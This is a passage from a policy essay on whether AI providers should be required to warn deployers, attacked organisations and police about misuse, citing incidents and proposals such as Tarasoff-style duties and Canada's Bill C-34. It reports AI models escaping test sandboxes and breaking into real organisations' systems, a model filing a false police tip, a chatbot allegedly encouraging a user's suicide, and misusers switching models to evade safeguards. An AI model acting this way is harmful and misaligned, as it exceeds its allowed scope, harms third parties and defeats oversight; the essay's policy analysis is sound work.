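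In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, but gives no date for any private warning to Hugging Face.

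The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It began on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Claude had been told to attack a simulated target with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, but was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account on 30 July. The other two had not noticed the intrusions.

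These notices were fast, but they may not have reached everyone affected. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One system belonged to a security company, which Anthropic counts among the three victims. Anthropic also alerted the site that had hosted the package, but it doesn't mention the owners of the other systems. In another incident, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a spokesperson declined to identify the companies. Anyone with data in that database would therefore have to hear about it from the company.

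Anthropic's search had also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The company says it has notified all affected parties, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026).

The incident in Philadelphia did less damage but drew an angrier response. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had told to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, two days before it published a report on this and other unintended actions. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator,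 according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic told reporters that it had notified every government agency involved in the incidents and briefed the White House.

*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained of going months without being told. They were told after 81 days. But Anthropic did not discover the tip for more than two months, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. If that is right, Anthropic told the police less than three weeks after discovering the tip. Under a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, the police would have been told about two weeks sooner at most.

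The same is true of the break-ins. Anthropic took three days to notify the first three organisations, but it had taken about three months to discover the earliest of those incidents and about seven months to discover the January incident. A duty to notify would have done little to shorten the delays in discovery. To do that, the law would have to make providers check what their models are doing during tests.

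### Objections and replies

Critics of discretion doubt that a company will report on itself fairly, and Diab acknowledges the concern that leaving such decisions to for-profit companies is too risky. A provider that warns a victim may reveal that its product helped the attacker, which is bad publicity and possibly grounds for a lawsuit. Supporters can answer that providers also need customers to trust them, and that Anthropic publicly disclosed its models' break-ins within a week of finding them.

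That answer is only partly convincing, because the provider chooses what to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, and outsiders have little to check them against. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable statements without asking meaningful questions. A company can also gain a reputation for openness from its public reports while leaving individual victims uninformed.

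Discretion also allows standards to vary, and people who misuse AI already take advantage of differences between providers. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform for virologists sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Researchers at the Chinese AI company Zhipu switched from one of Anthropic's models to an older one and to a rival's because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Criminals could likewise avoid a provider known for calling the police and choose one known for keeping quiet.

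Diab's negotiated agreements might narrow these differences, at least among providers willing to sign. A legal duty would also bind providers that refuse, but only those within the country's jurisdiction. It would have no effect on a model that someone runs on their own computers, as the builder of Mali's surveillance system did.

The objection that nobody can check a provider's decision to stay silent is harder to answer. Neither the Philadelphia police nor the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July knew anything had happened, and if Anthropic had said nothing, they might never have found out. Anthropic discovered the first three break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and the fourth because it was preparing material for an outside reviewer.

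Providers could keep the choice of whether to notify anyone, but record their reasons in each serious case where they decide not to. An independent auditor could then inspect the records and question those decisions. The law would have to require both the records and the inspections, because the companies with the most to hide would probably not join a voluntary scheme.

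## The case for a duty to tell deployers and attacked organisations

A duty to notify would require the provider to warn a deployer while it could still suspend the user, or an attacked organisation while it could still change its passwords. An auditor who asks why the provider gave no warning will usually do so too late to help either of them.

Few people have argued publicly for such a duty on AI providers, so most of the case comes from what providers already do and from similar rules, such as the GDPR's requirement that a processor report data breaches to the controller. The closest academic proposal, *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020), predates ChatGPT. It proposed that companies selling AI over the internet look for signs of misuse in their customers' requests. It focused on possible misuse by the customers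 themselves, such as using a face recognition service to watch a whole population, so it supports monitoring customers more strongly than warning them.

### The argument for telling deployers

Supporters can make four claims, though none holds in every case: the provider can see misuse that the deployer cannot; only the deployer can identify the end user; the deployer suffers the harm and can fix its cause; and telling a business partner is less intrusive than reporting to the police.

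A deployer can see every conversation in its own product and run its own checks, for instance with OpenAI's free moderation tool. But it can't see other deployers' traffic, where the same attacker may be active. Its logs also won't show what a thief does with a stolen key, because the thief can send requests straight to the provider. The provider would at least see the volume of those requests. Javadi and colleagues point out that AI services charge by use and so already monitor transactions to some degree. Even a provider that stores no prompts could therefore spot a key whose use had multiplied overnight.

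A deployer that sends safety identifiers can easily identify the end user by hashing all its users' email addresses and finding the one that matches the reported identifier. If the user hadn't logged in, the identifier may lead only to a browser session. If the deployer sent no identifiers, the provider can tell it only that misuse occurred somewhere in its traffic. A law could make identifiers compulsory, although deployers already have a strong reason to send them to OpenAI, because without them all of a deployer's users can lose access over one user's misuse.

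In case B, the deployer clearly suffers harm from the stolen key and can stop it by revoking the key. Google Cloud, for example, holds customers responsible for charges that result from poorly secured resources. In case A, the bank can suspend the user who wanted malware and stop that person from opening a new account. OpenAI leaves that second task to deployers because its own block applies only to the code. The reason to notify the target as well is that the malware would mostly hurt someone other than the bank, and the bank may care about little beyond keeping its access to the model.

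The bank already holds the conversation and knows the customer, so the provider would add only its suspicion. The bank might then call the police, but it could first check whether the user was one of its own testers. The attacked organisation has no relationship with the user and no claim to see the conversation. But it can defend itself without the user's name if it learns which systems the attacker was after and what traces to look for.

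### What providers tell deployers now

OpenAI has the most detailed published procedure. It sorts biology and chemistry requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. A deployer whose traffic repeatedly reaches a high risk level gets an error and a warning email, and usually has seven days before the cut-off described earlier. If OpenAI instead blocks one end user's safety identifier, it cannot currently undo the block. The deployer could presumably issue that user a new identifier, whether because it was convinced the user was innocent or because it didn't care.

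The cybersecurity procedure also has a seven-day period, but this appears to be the length of the suspension. Once suspicious activity passes a threshold, requests fail with the error code `cyber_policy`, and a deployer that needs access back sooner has to contact support. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also stops individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer. The error code reaches the deployer's software almost at once, but an engineer who finds it in a log learns only the general subject of the problem.

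OpenAI has since added notices about individual end users, which its guide to safety checks did not mention in June 2026 but did by November. OpenAI's *Webhook Events* describes them as webhooks, automatic messages to a web address that the deployer has chosen. OpenAI sends one when it issues a warning about a safety identifier or deactivates an identifier. The message contains a case number, which the deployer's software uses to fetch the details. According to OpenAI's *Safety*, these are the time, the identifier, whether the case is a warning or a deactivation, and a reason, which may be blank. These notices are the closest yet to what a duty would require, but they reach only deployers that send identifiers and set up the webhook.

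Microsoft emails an Azure customer only after the review described earlier has confirmed abuse. It also notifies customers that have opted out of human review.

Azure customers can also use a dashboard that lists their own "potentially abusive" end users by code. It gives each user a score from 0 to 1, based on their requests and behaviour, and shows how the score has changed. Microsoft tells customers to check the scores against other evidence before they suspend anyone. To get the list, a customer must send user codes, turn on a content filter and connect its own database to store the results. The dashboard's statistics on blocked content cover hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, so a request for malware might not affect a user's score. A separate Microsoft alert can notify a customer's security team when someone tries to jailbreak its application.

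Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives less detail. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their whole account reach certain thresholds, though it can pinpoint violations more precisely for customers that pass on user codes. If it puts an organisation on hold over unusual activity, members see this when they log in and can ask for a review.

Google commits to less. Under its *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API, it "may reach out" by email to understand a customer's use and help bring it within the rules. It may also limit, suspend or close the account. Google Cloud also says it "may reach out" about prompts that its classifiers have flagged. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from human review of those prompts by default, so Google may have less to tell them.

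Amazon Web Services (AWS) may ask Bedrock customers for information about their use of the service, and may suspend those that don't answer. It sends these requests to the email address on the account, and customers are responsible for making sure someone reads them.

Most of these procedures apply to repeated or sustained violations. In case A, if an end user asked for help with malware once and then left, probably none of the five companies would send a notice. The procedures also treat the customer as the party that has to explain itself, because they exist to enforce the provider's rules. A law that only made current practice compulsory would therefore miss many of the cases that supporters of a duty care about.

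#### Models sold through a cloud company

A deployer that buys a model from a cloud company may hear about misuse from the cloud company, from the developer, or from neither. Developers can't see the traffic on AWS's Bedrock. In April 2026 AWS said it might give them anonymised classifier metrics, which could show that misuse was rising but not whose traffic it came from. Microsoft classes the Anthropic models on its platform as "Non-Microsoft Products", and Anthropic reportedly runs them, so any notice would presumably have to come from Anthropic.

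Google's arrangement is the most likely to cause confusion. Anthropic requires businesses that use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google Cloud to let Google share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both companies can then investigate the same traffic, and each might assume the other will contact the customer. The law could avoid this by placing the duty on whichever company finds the misuse, and letting it send the notice through the cloud company if it doesn't have the customer's contact details.

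#### Which notices are promises

Amazon's terms contain the clearest contractual promise to notify. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, quotes a clause under which AWS "will notify" a customer if it reasonably believes the customer's content breaks the law or the agreement. The customer then has two business days to remove the content before AWS may disable access to it. This period does not apply if AWS decides the content is illegal or threatens its services. The clause suits a hosted file better than a prompt a model has already answered, and it does more to protect the customer from sudden removal than to warn of an attack.

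Google Cloud monitors for abuse under its terms of service, but it can choose whether to contact the customer. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic describe their warnings in guides and help pages, which they can rewrite. OpenAI says its enforcement criteria may change as usage changes or when it releases new models. A duty would give deployers a right to be notified, whichever company they bought from.

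### What a useful notice would contain

Some developers complain that the notices they get are too vague to act on. Their accounts are one-sided and can't show how common the problem is, but they illustrate what a deployer might need to know. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer posting as sergeykomlev describes using Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build a tool for exporting account records from the developer's own platform. About a day later, the developer received a warning for "Cyber Abuse" and appealed, but the response did not identify the prompt, the rule or the behaviour to avoid. Someone later replied in the thread that this was useful feedback but gave no date for any change.

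Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, reported that Microsoft had temporarily blocked a company's entire connection to an OpenAI model on Azure. Alvarez thought the cause might be medical students uploading study material with explicit terminology, and had expected the service to refuse only the offending request. If Microsoft had sent a notice identifying the request, the company could have checked that guess.

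Providers have a good reason to withhold some details, because an attacker who learns exactly what triggered a classifier can rewrite the prompt to avoid it. But a provider can identify the request it flagged without revealing what triggered the classifier. OpenAI already does this in its alerts about AI agents that may have misread their instructions. Those alerts include the model, the request and response codes, and a broad category such as unintended data transfer. Its misuse cases, as documented, include neither the model nor a request code. Yet OpenAI asks customers who contest repeated blocks to supply the model, the time and the request code if they have one, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

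The table below gives a possible minimum for cases A to C. Every notice would also need a case number and a contact who can answer questions.

| | Case A: to the bank | Case A: to the target | Case B: to the key's owner | Case C: to the employer, for a business account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider saw | An end user asking for help with malware | Signs that someone is preparing an attack on a named system | Unusual requests made with one key | Text in a prompt that looks like customer records |
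| How to find it | Safety identifier, request codes, times and time zone | Times and technical traces, such as server addresses | Name or last characters of the key, first and last suspicious requests, network addresses | Workspace, request code and time |
| How sure it is | Whether a person reviewed the exchange, and whether the model helped | Whether there is evidence of an actual attempt or break-in | Whether the key appeared in public or only its traffic looked odd | Whether anything suggests the records are real |
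| What it has done | Blocked the user, or not | Closed the attacker's account, or not | Suspended the key, or not | Usually nothing |
| First step for the recipient | Preserve records and review the user's account | Search its logs for the traces | Revoke the key, then check activity and charges | Ask whether it had approved this use |
| What to leave out | How the classifier works | The names of the user and the bank | Details of the thief's other victims | The records and the employee's other conversations |

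The duty to notify the target is the hardest to draft. If the user only named the target, the provider has evidence that the user wants to attack it and perhaps some unfinished code. Warning every company named in a chat would produce many useless messages. A sensible trigger would be evidence that an attack is under way or that the user has specific knowledge of the target's systems, such as a working password.

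The form of a notice also affects how quickly its recipient can respond. Dininger and Sundararajan (2025), in *Introducing Google Cloud Abuse Event Logging to enable automated incident remediation*, explain that Google Cloud used to send abuse notices only by email, which made them hard to handle consistently or automatically. It now also writes each one to the customer's logs in a structured format. Customers can program their systems to respond even when nobody is reading email, for example by shutting down a machine on which an intruder is mining cryptocurrency. Google calls the service "best-effort", so it isn't guaranteed, and organisations may not act on the warnings they receive.

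### Who should hear about leaked data

#### A stolen key

The provider should tell the owner of the account. Google Cloud already says it notifies affected customers when it becomes aware of abuse. Its examples include keys and other credentials that a customer may have published by accident. It advises the customer to review recent activity, revoke the credentials, replace all others in the affected projects and delete anything an intruder has created. A provider that finds a key on a public website can send this notice before anyone misuses the key, and without reading any prompts.

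A provider should notify an account's owner even if it suspects the owner of the misuse. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, the user alabunskiy says OpenAI closed the account of a company that had used it only for three small demonstrations on its website. Alabunskiy suspects that someone had stolen a key, but says OpenAI did not explain what it had found, even after an appeal. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that suspicion is right. The times and network addresses of the requests would have helped the company find out, and would have revealed little if it was guilty.

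Someone who steals a deployer's key may also control the account's contact address, so deployers should name a security contact outside the account in advance. The provider should separately warn any organisation the thief has attacked, since the deployer may not know about those attacks.

#### A deployer's records in a stranger's prompt

Suppose a user with no connection to a retailer uploads 10,000 of its customer records and asks the model to sort them by income. The provider should tell the retailer, which can look for a break-in and has its own duties towards the people in the records. The provider generally shouldn't contact those people itself, because it would have to use the leaked details to reach them, and many wouldn't know why an AI company was writing.

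Existing law covers this case poorly. Even if the retailer is a customer of the same provider, the GDPR's processor rule probably doesn't apply, because the provider did not receive these records while working for the retailer. The provider also has to work out whose records they are. Column names or email addresses may point to the retailer, but the retailer may have sold the list or given it to a contractor.

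The user could also be a journalist, a lawyer or a whistleblower examining leaked files. Notifying the company the files came from could expose the source, even if the notice contained no names, because the company might know who had access to those records. The duty should therefore apply only when there is some further sign of crime, such as a ransom note or an attempt to sell the data. The first message should describe the type of data and the approximate number of records, and the provider should confirm that it has reached the right company before sharing more.

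#### An employee's own paste

If the employee in case C pasted the customer records into a business account, the employer is the provider's customer and should receive any notice. But the employer may have bought the service for this kind of work, in which case every notice would be a false alarm. Letting employers choose whether to receive these alerts would make more sense than requiring them for every paste.

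If the employee used a personal account, the employee is the customer. The provider could show a warning suggesting that the employee delete the text and tell the employer. A duty to contact the employer directly would require the provider to find out where its users work, which would intrude on far more people than make this mistake. If the provider warns only the employee, some employers will never learn of the leak.

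### How a warning could do harm

#### The deployer may be the wrongdoer

Anthropic's dating app case shows that Javadi and colleagues were right to worry about dishonest customers. The studio that built those apps was the deployer, so telling it that someone was using Claude to deceive people would have been pointless. A dishonest deployer could also invent safety identifiers, blame the misuse on a nonexistent user and continue under a new identifier.

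The duty would therefore need an exception when the provider has reasonable grounds to suspect the deployer. A provider might abuse that exception to avoid awkward conversations, so it should have to record its grounds. It should still have to warn an attacked organisation, which needs the notice just as much whoever the attacker is.

#### The notice may reach the suspect

Telling a deployer about misuse can amount to tipping off, which means letting a suspect know that someone has reported or is investigating them. If the deployer is a bank, for example, it may tell the user why it is closing their account, or the suspect may be the bank employee who reads the provider's notices.

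Much of this risk already exists, because a user who is blocked and gets nothing but errors will soon guess why. The conflict arises mainly when the provider or the police want to leave the suspect's access open while they investigate. In those cases the law could let the police ask for a short delay. The delay should apply separately to each recipient, because a reason that may justify keeping the bank uninformed for a week doesn't justify leaving a hospital exposed to an attack for the same week.

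In case D, the planned shooting, the conflict may be unavoidable. If the threat appears in a deployer's app, the provider or the police may have to ask the deployer who wrote it. They could send the request to a named security contact, with an instruction to preserve the records and not tell the user for a fixed period. This secrecy can harm innocent people. For example, a novelist whose chapter looked like a plan can't clear up the mistake without knowing about it. The instruction should therefore expire unless the police renew it.

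#### An employer may learn private things

Employees ask workplace chatbots about illnesses, debts and how to report their employer to a regulator. A false alarm could draw a manager's attention to such a conversation. Leaving its text out of the notice helps only a little if the employer stores conversations, because the employer can use the request code to find it.

According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, only a workspace owner, not an administrator, can set up alerts about agents in a company's ChatGPT workspace. Once an alert reaches the company's server, however, the company decides who reads it. A duty could at least restrict notices about staff to serious misuse that a person has reviewed, and exclude self-harm and other health matters, because helping an employee in distress is more important than notifying the employer. Human review would delay the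 notices, but speed matters less here than in case B, where the provider can report a stolen key without revealing anything about an employee.

#### A warning to one customer may expose another

If a thief uses a bank's stolen key to attack a hospital, the hospital may want to know where the attack came from. Naming the bank would reveal its security failure, perhaps before the bank knew. The hospital can usually defend itself with the attack times and the addresses of the servers the thief used. Those addresses need checking, because the servers may belong to another company that the thief has hacked.

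Prompts create a similar problem because one conversation may contain passwords from several victims, and forwarding all of it to each victim would expose the others' passwords. The provider would have to write a separate notice for each victim, which takes time in a large attack. It could send a short warning immediately, then send the details once it has removed other organisations' data.

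## The case for a duty to report threats to the authorities

A bank can suspend a user who asks for malware, and the owner of a stolen key can revoke it. In case D, the planned shooting, nobody the provider could warn privately can stop the threat so easily. A deployer can close the account, and the intended victims, if known, can try to stay away, but only the police can search a house or take away a gun. Supporters of a duty to report therefore want the law to require providers to tell the authorities about serious threats to life. Much of the recent argument concerns a mass shooting in Canada.

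### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had been describing gun violence scenarios. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort) says about a dozen employees then reviewed the messages. OpenAI debated the case internally, then banned the account but did not call the police, because it saw no credible and imminent threat. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes the company's threshold for reporting as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

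On 10 February 2026, roughly eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar killed herself and eight other people, six of them children, in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI told the authorities about the account only afterwards. Van Dort concludes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not reporting it earlier, and would have broken no US law. Canada's privacy statute and the US Stored Communications Act both allow a company to disclose personal information to officials in an emergency but do not require it.

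The police already knew a good deal about the shooter. Diab recounts that officers had gone to her home on several mental-health calls and that she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. The police had also seized firearms from the household, and their lawful owner, who was not the shooter, had petitioned to get them back. Diab thinks this points to a failure of the mental-health and crisis systems more than of AI regulation.

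The same facts can support a duty to report. The police knew about the guns and the illness, and OpenAI knew about the messages, but nobody had both sets of information. A report might have been more useful here than in a case where the police had never heard of the person. It might also have changed nothing, since officers already had reasons to worry and had acted on some of them.

Owen (2026), in *B.C. may ‘use the courts’ to sue OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reports that British Columbia's attorney general said everyone was shocked to learn that a call to the police might have prevented the Tumbler Ridge killings. No evidence made public so far shows that a call would have prevented them.

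#### The lawsuits

In early September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI. Premier David Eby blamed the company for walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). On 21 September, the province announced that it had sued OpenAI in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

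About a week later, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. Prime Minister Mark Carney responded that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It was unclear whether he meant a bill already before Parliament or a new one, according to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026).

The coaching allegation, if true, would matter greatly to a court deciding whether ChatGPT was a defective product, but it matters less to whether OpenAI should have called the police. Even if ChatGPT had refused every request, OpenAI's reviewers would still have seen the user's own words.

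#### OpenAI's criteria before and after

According to Van Dort, Canadian officials who met OpenAI in February 2026 got no substantial new safety measures from the company. In early March its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised Canada's AI minister that, besides the direct police line and the review of past cases, OpenAI would work with specialists in privacy, mental health and law enforcement on how it identifies and reviews high-risk users. The minister also planned to ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model. According to arcanistzed's Substack commentary, *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, OpenAI later told the government that it was strengthening its referral criteria.

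By April 2026, OpenAI had changed its public wording from "may refer" to "we notify". Its reviewers can now take a threat seriously even if the user gives no target, weapon or date, but the risk still has to be imminent.

Because the shooting came so long after the ban, the reviewers may have been right in June 2025 that nothing was imminent. A law that only made OpenAI's threshold compulsory might therefore have produced no report. To cover a case like this one, a duty would have to apply to serious dangers that are not imminent, and it would then also lead to reports about more people who would never have hurt anyone.

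### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

US courts and legislatures have already had to decide when someone who hears a threat must act on it. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors decided he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police orally and in writing. The police found Poddar rational, made him promise to stay away from Tarasoff, and released him. He later killed her. Her parents sued, arguing that the doctors and the police should have warned the family or confined Poddar.

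US law does not generally require people to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with the patient. If a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. The words "should determine" mean that a therapist who carelessly misses the danger can also be liable.

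California put the principle into a statute in 1985. A 2013 amendment changed the duty from "warn and protect" to "protect", and therapists can satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 allow therapists to disclose threats but don't require it, and four have neither rule.

The facts of *Tarasoff* suggest that notifying the police may not be enough. The doctors notified them in writing, and the police let Poddar go. California's statute therefore has therapists try to warn the victim too, but that works only if the patient has named someone. A person planning to attack a school or a crowd may not have chosen a particular victim.

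### Extending the duty to AI companies

Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, thinks courts could develop a duty for AI companies similar to that of therapists. A therapist must act because they have special knowledge about a dangerous person and some responsibility for them. An AI company may also learn that a user is dangerous, and it controls that user's access to the product. Lior would start by limiting the duty to conversations that the company's automated systems have flagged. OpenAI's decision in June 2025 is a relatively easy case under this approach, because the classifiers flagged the messages and people then read them.

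Such a duty would also give victims a simpler lawsuit. To claim that a chatbot is a defective product, a victim has to identify the defect, which is hard when even its makers cannot fully explain how it produces an answer. In a negligence case, the court would decide a more familiar question, whether the company acted reasonably once it had warning signs. Depending on the case, that might mean restricting the account, calling the police or contacting someone the user had named in advance.

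Lior has several reservations. Even trained psychotherapists struggle to predict violence, and the staff who review an AI company's chats may have no such training. Many users who talk about violence name no victim, and courts have disagreed about how clearly a threat must identify a person before anyone owes that person a duty. An AI company also has millions of users, far more than a therapist has patients, and many of them discuss their health, relationships and legal troubles. At that scale, even a careful company would probably make many false reports. A broad duty could lead companies to monitor users more closely and pass what they find to governments. It could also lead them to avoid monitoring altogether, though Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence.

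Lior argues that the duty would in one respect suit AI companies better than therapists, because a therapist who gives a warning has to break a professional promise of confidentiality, while AI companies are bound by much weaker norms. This is the least convincing part of the argument. A court would face fewer legal obstacles, but people may confide in a chatbot without knowing how weakly the law protects them, and a false report would harm them as much as it would harm a therapist's patient.

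#### Gavalas v. Google

Lior tests the idea on a lawsuit Jonathan Gavalas's father filed against Google on 4 March 2026. The complaint describes a romantic relationship between Gavalas and Google's Gemini chatbot, and alleges that Gemini encouraged him to take his own life so they could be together. According to the complaint, his account was flagged 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content. Google allegedly never restricted or suspended the account, even after Gavalas sent Gemini pictures of knives and a video in which he wept and said he loved the chatbot.

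Lior suggests that so many flags could be grounds for a claim that Google had a duty to step in. The 38 flags alone do not show that any employee knew about Gavalas, because software can flag a message that nobody reads. If they went unread, they might not trigger a duty based on actual knowledge, like the federal duty on child sexual abuse material, but a court applying the *Tarasoff* standard could ask why nobody had looked.

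The Gavalas case is a stronger argument for intervening in some way than for calling the police. The main danger was to Gavalas himself, and a relative or crisis worker may help a suicidal person more than a police officer would. Lior accepts that it is harder to say whom the company should notify in such cases, and suggests that even adult users might need to name an emergency contact.

### The missing relationship

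Critics of the analogy can object that a chatbot company's relationship with its users is nothing like a therapist's with a patient. A therapist has training, has met the patient and can ask what a remark meant, whereas the company's reviewer reads a transcript and has usually never spoken to the person who wrote it. The court also made its exception because of the therapist's relationship with the patient.

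A supporter can point to some similarities between AI providers and therapists. A provider may hold months of one person's conversations, perhaps more words than a therapist hears in a year, and some users treat a chatbot as a therapist. But the provider may not have studied this record, and a reviewer may open it for the first time when a flag appears. Lior concedes that the nature of the relationship must limit the duty, and expects courts to work out the limits case by case.

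The objection has much less force against a statute, because a legislature can impose a duty without first finding a special relationship. Canadian law requires banks to report suspicious transactions, and Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report threats to life, though neither has a therapeutic relationship with its customers or users. But a legislature can't give a reviewer a therapist's knowledge of the person, so several proposals would have specialists examine a report before the police see it.

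### Who should receive the reports

Van Dort, writing for a University of Minnesota law journal, bases a proposal on the US system for reporting child sexual abuse. When a provider's algorithms flagged content as a serious threat, the provider would have to report it to a central tipline. The tipline would consult an independent organisation of experts, who would decide whether to tell the police. This would spare providers the hardest decisions. It would also reduce the risk of officers arriving at the home of someone who had done nothing illegal. That person might be frightened and react badly, and someone could get hurt.

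The independent commission of trained assessors that Diab rejects would work in a similar way. Its precedent is the agency that receives Canadian banks' reports of suspicious transactions and decides which to pass on to law enforcement.

Canada's government has chosen a weaker option. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would give providers official guidance on when to call the police. The table compares this option with the other designs.

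| Design | Trigger | Recipient | Who decides whether to tell the police | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tarasoff*-style duty, as Lior proposes | A serious danger that the provider recognised or should have recognised | The police, the victim or an emergency contact, depending on the case | The provider, though a court may judge the decision later | The duty covers only conversations that automated systems flag |
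| Tipline, as Van Dort proposes | Content that a provider's algorithms flag as a serious threat | A central tipline | Independent experts | Experts screen reports before the police see them |
| Bank-style commission, as Diab describes it | Activity that a provider finds concerning | An independent commission | Professional threat assessors | Assessors screen reports before the police see them |
| Article 18 of the Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | Nobody, because the report is compulsory | The Act imposes no general duty to monitor |
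| Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | The national police | The provider, with guidance from a regulator | The regulator must consult the Privacy Commissioner on the guidance |

Van Dort concedes that the tipline might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether the threat was credible and imminent. The result would depend on whether the law required reports of "credible threats of serious imminent harm" or of any content that algorithms flag as a serious threat, since the article mentions both. Under the first standard, OpenAI could have decided in June 2025 that it had nothing to report. The second would probably have sent the messages to the tipline at once, along with many false alarms, such as crime novels and angry jokes.

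A workable trigger probably lies between the two. The law could require a report once a trained reviewer has read the conversation and reasonably suspects a serious danger, whether or not it is imminent. The experts would then receive fewer cases, and OpenAI would have had to send them this one only if its reviewers had suspected such a danger. Some of them may have, since the Wall Street Journal article that Van Dort cites reported that employees raised alarms months before the shooting.

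The experts would also need enough information to assess each report. Van Dort describes child-abuse reports as including the full communication and identifying details, but the federal statute lets the provider decide whether to include them. This is less of a problem for an illegal image than for a threat, which may make sense only alongside the surrounding messages. A law on threats would have to make providers include at least part of the conversation, which would expose more of an innocent user's private life.

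The assessors would see more than the fragments that worry Diab if the law let them check whether the police already knew the person. In the Tumbler Ridge case, such a check could have linked the messages to the mental-health calls and the seized guns. But a flag from a company's software could then lead officials to search someone's police records, so the law would need to limit how long they could keep the results if they found no danger.

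When someone says they are leaving for the school now, providers would need to call the police directly and inform the intermediary afterwards.

The US Congress might also have to amend the Stored Communications Act. The Act's emergency exception lets providers disclose information to the government when they believe the disclosure can't wait, so it might not cover a report about a danger with no known date or a report to a private tipline. The Act already has a separate exception for reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Congress could add another for threats.

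### Canada's Bill C-34

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would cover large social media services and publicly available chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, including friendship or therapeutic support. Regulations would set the number of users at which a chatbot comes under the law, and the government could add smaller chatbots that pose a significant risk.

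Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets the user talk to a person. *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (DLA Piper, 2026) describes this requirement as almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. A crisis worker who heard the user describe a planned shooting might call the police, but the user can close the window without contacting the service, and section 51 doesn't require anyone at the company to read what the user wrote.

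The bill states that operators need not search proactively for harmful content. But in practice, a chatbot cannot interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill unless software checks every message for such intentions. Operators would therefore collect many possible warning signs, whether or not they acted on them.

#### Guidance on calling the police

Section 17 of the bill requires a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what information it should provide, and how. The guidelines must cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill does not require operators to report threats of violence to the police.

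This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the danger need not be imminent. It could well have covered the messages that OpenAI's staff reviewed in June 2025. However, an operator would not break the law merely by ignoring the guidelines, because the bill's penalties are for breaches of the Act itself, its regulations and the Commission's orders. The Commission can impose a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If an operator disobeys an order, a court can instead fine it up to C$20 million or 5 per cent of that revenue, whichever is greater.

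The Commission must consult the RCMP before it issues the guidelines. It must also consult the Privacy Commissioner and explain why if it rejects a recommendation. These safeguards matter, but the guidelines they apply to are only advisory.

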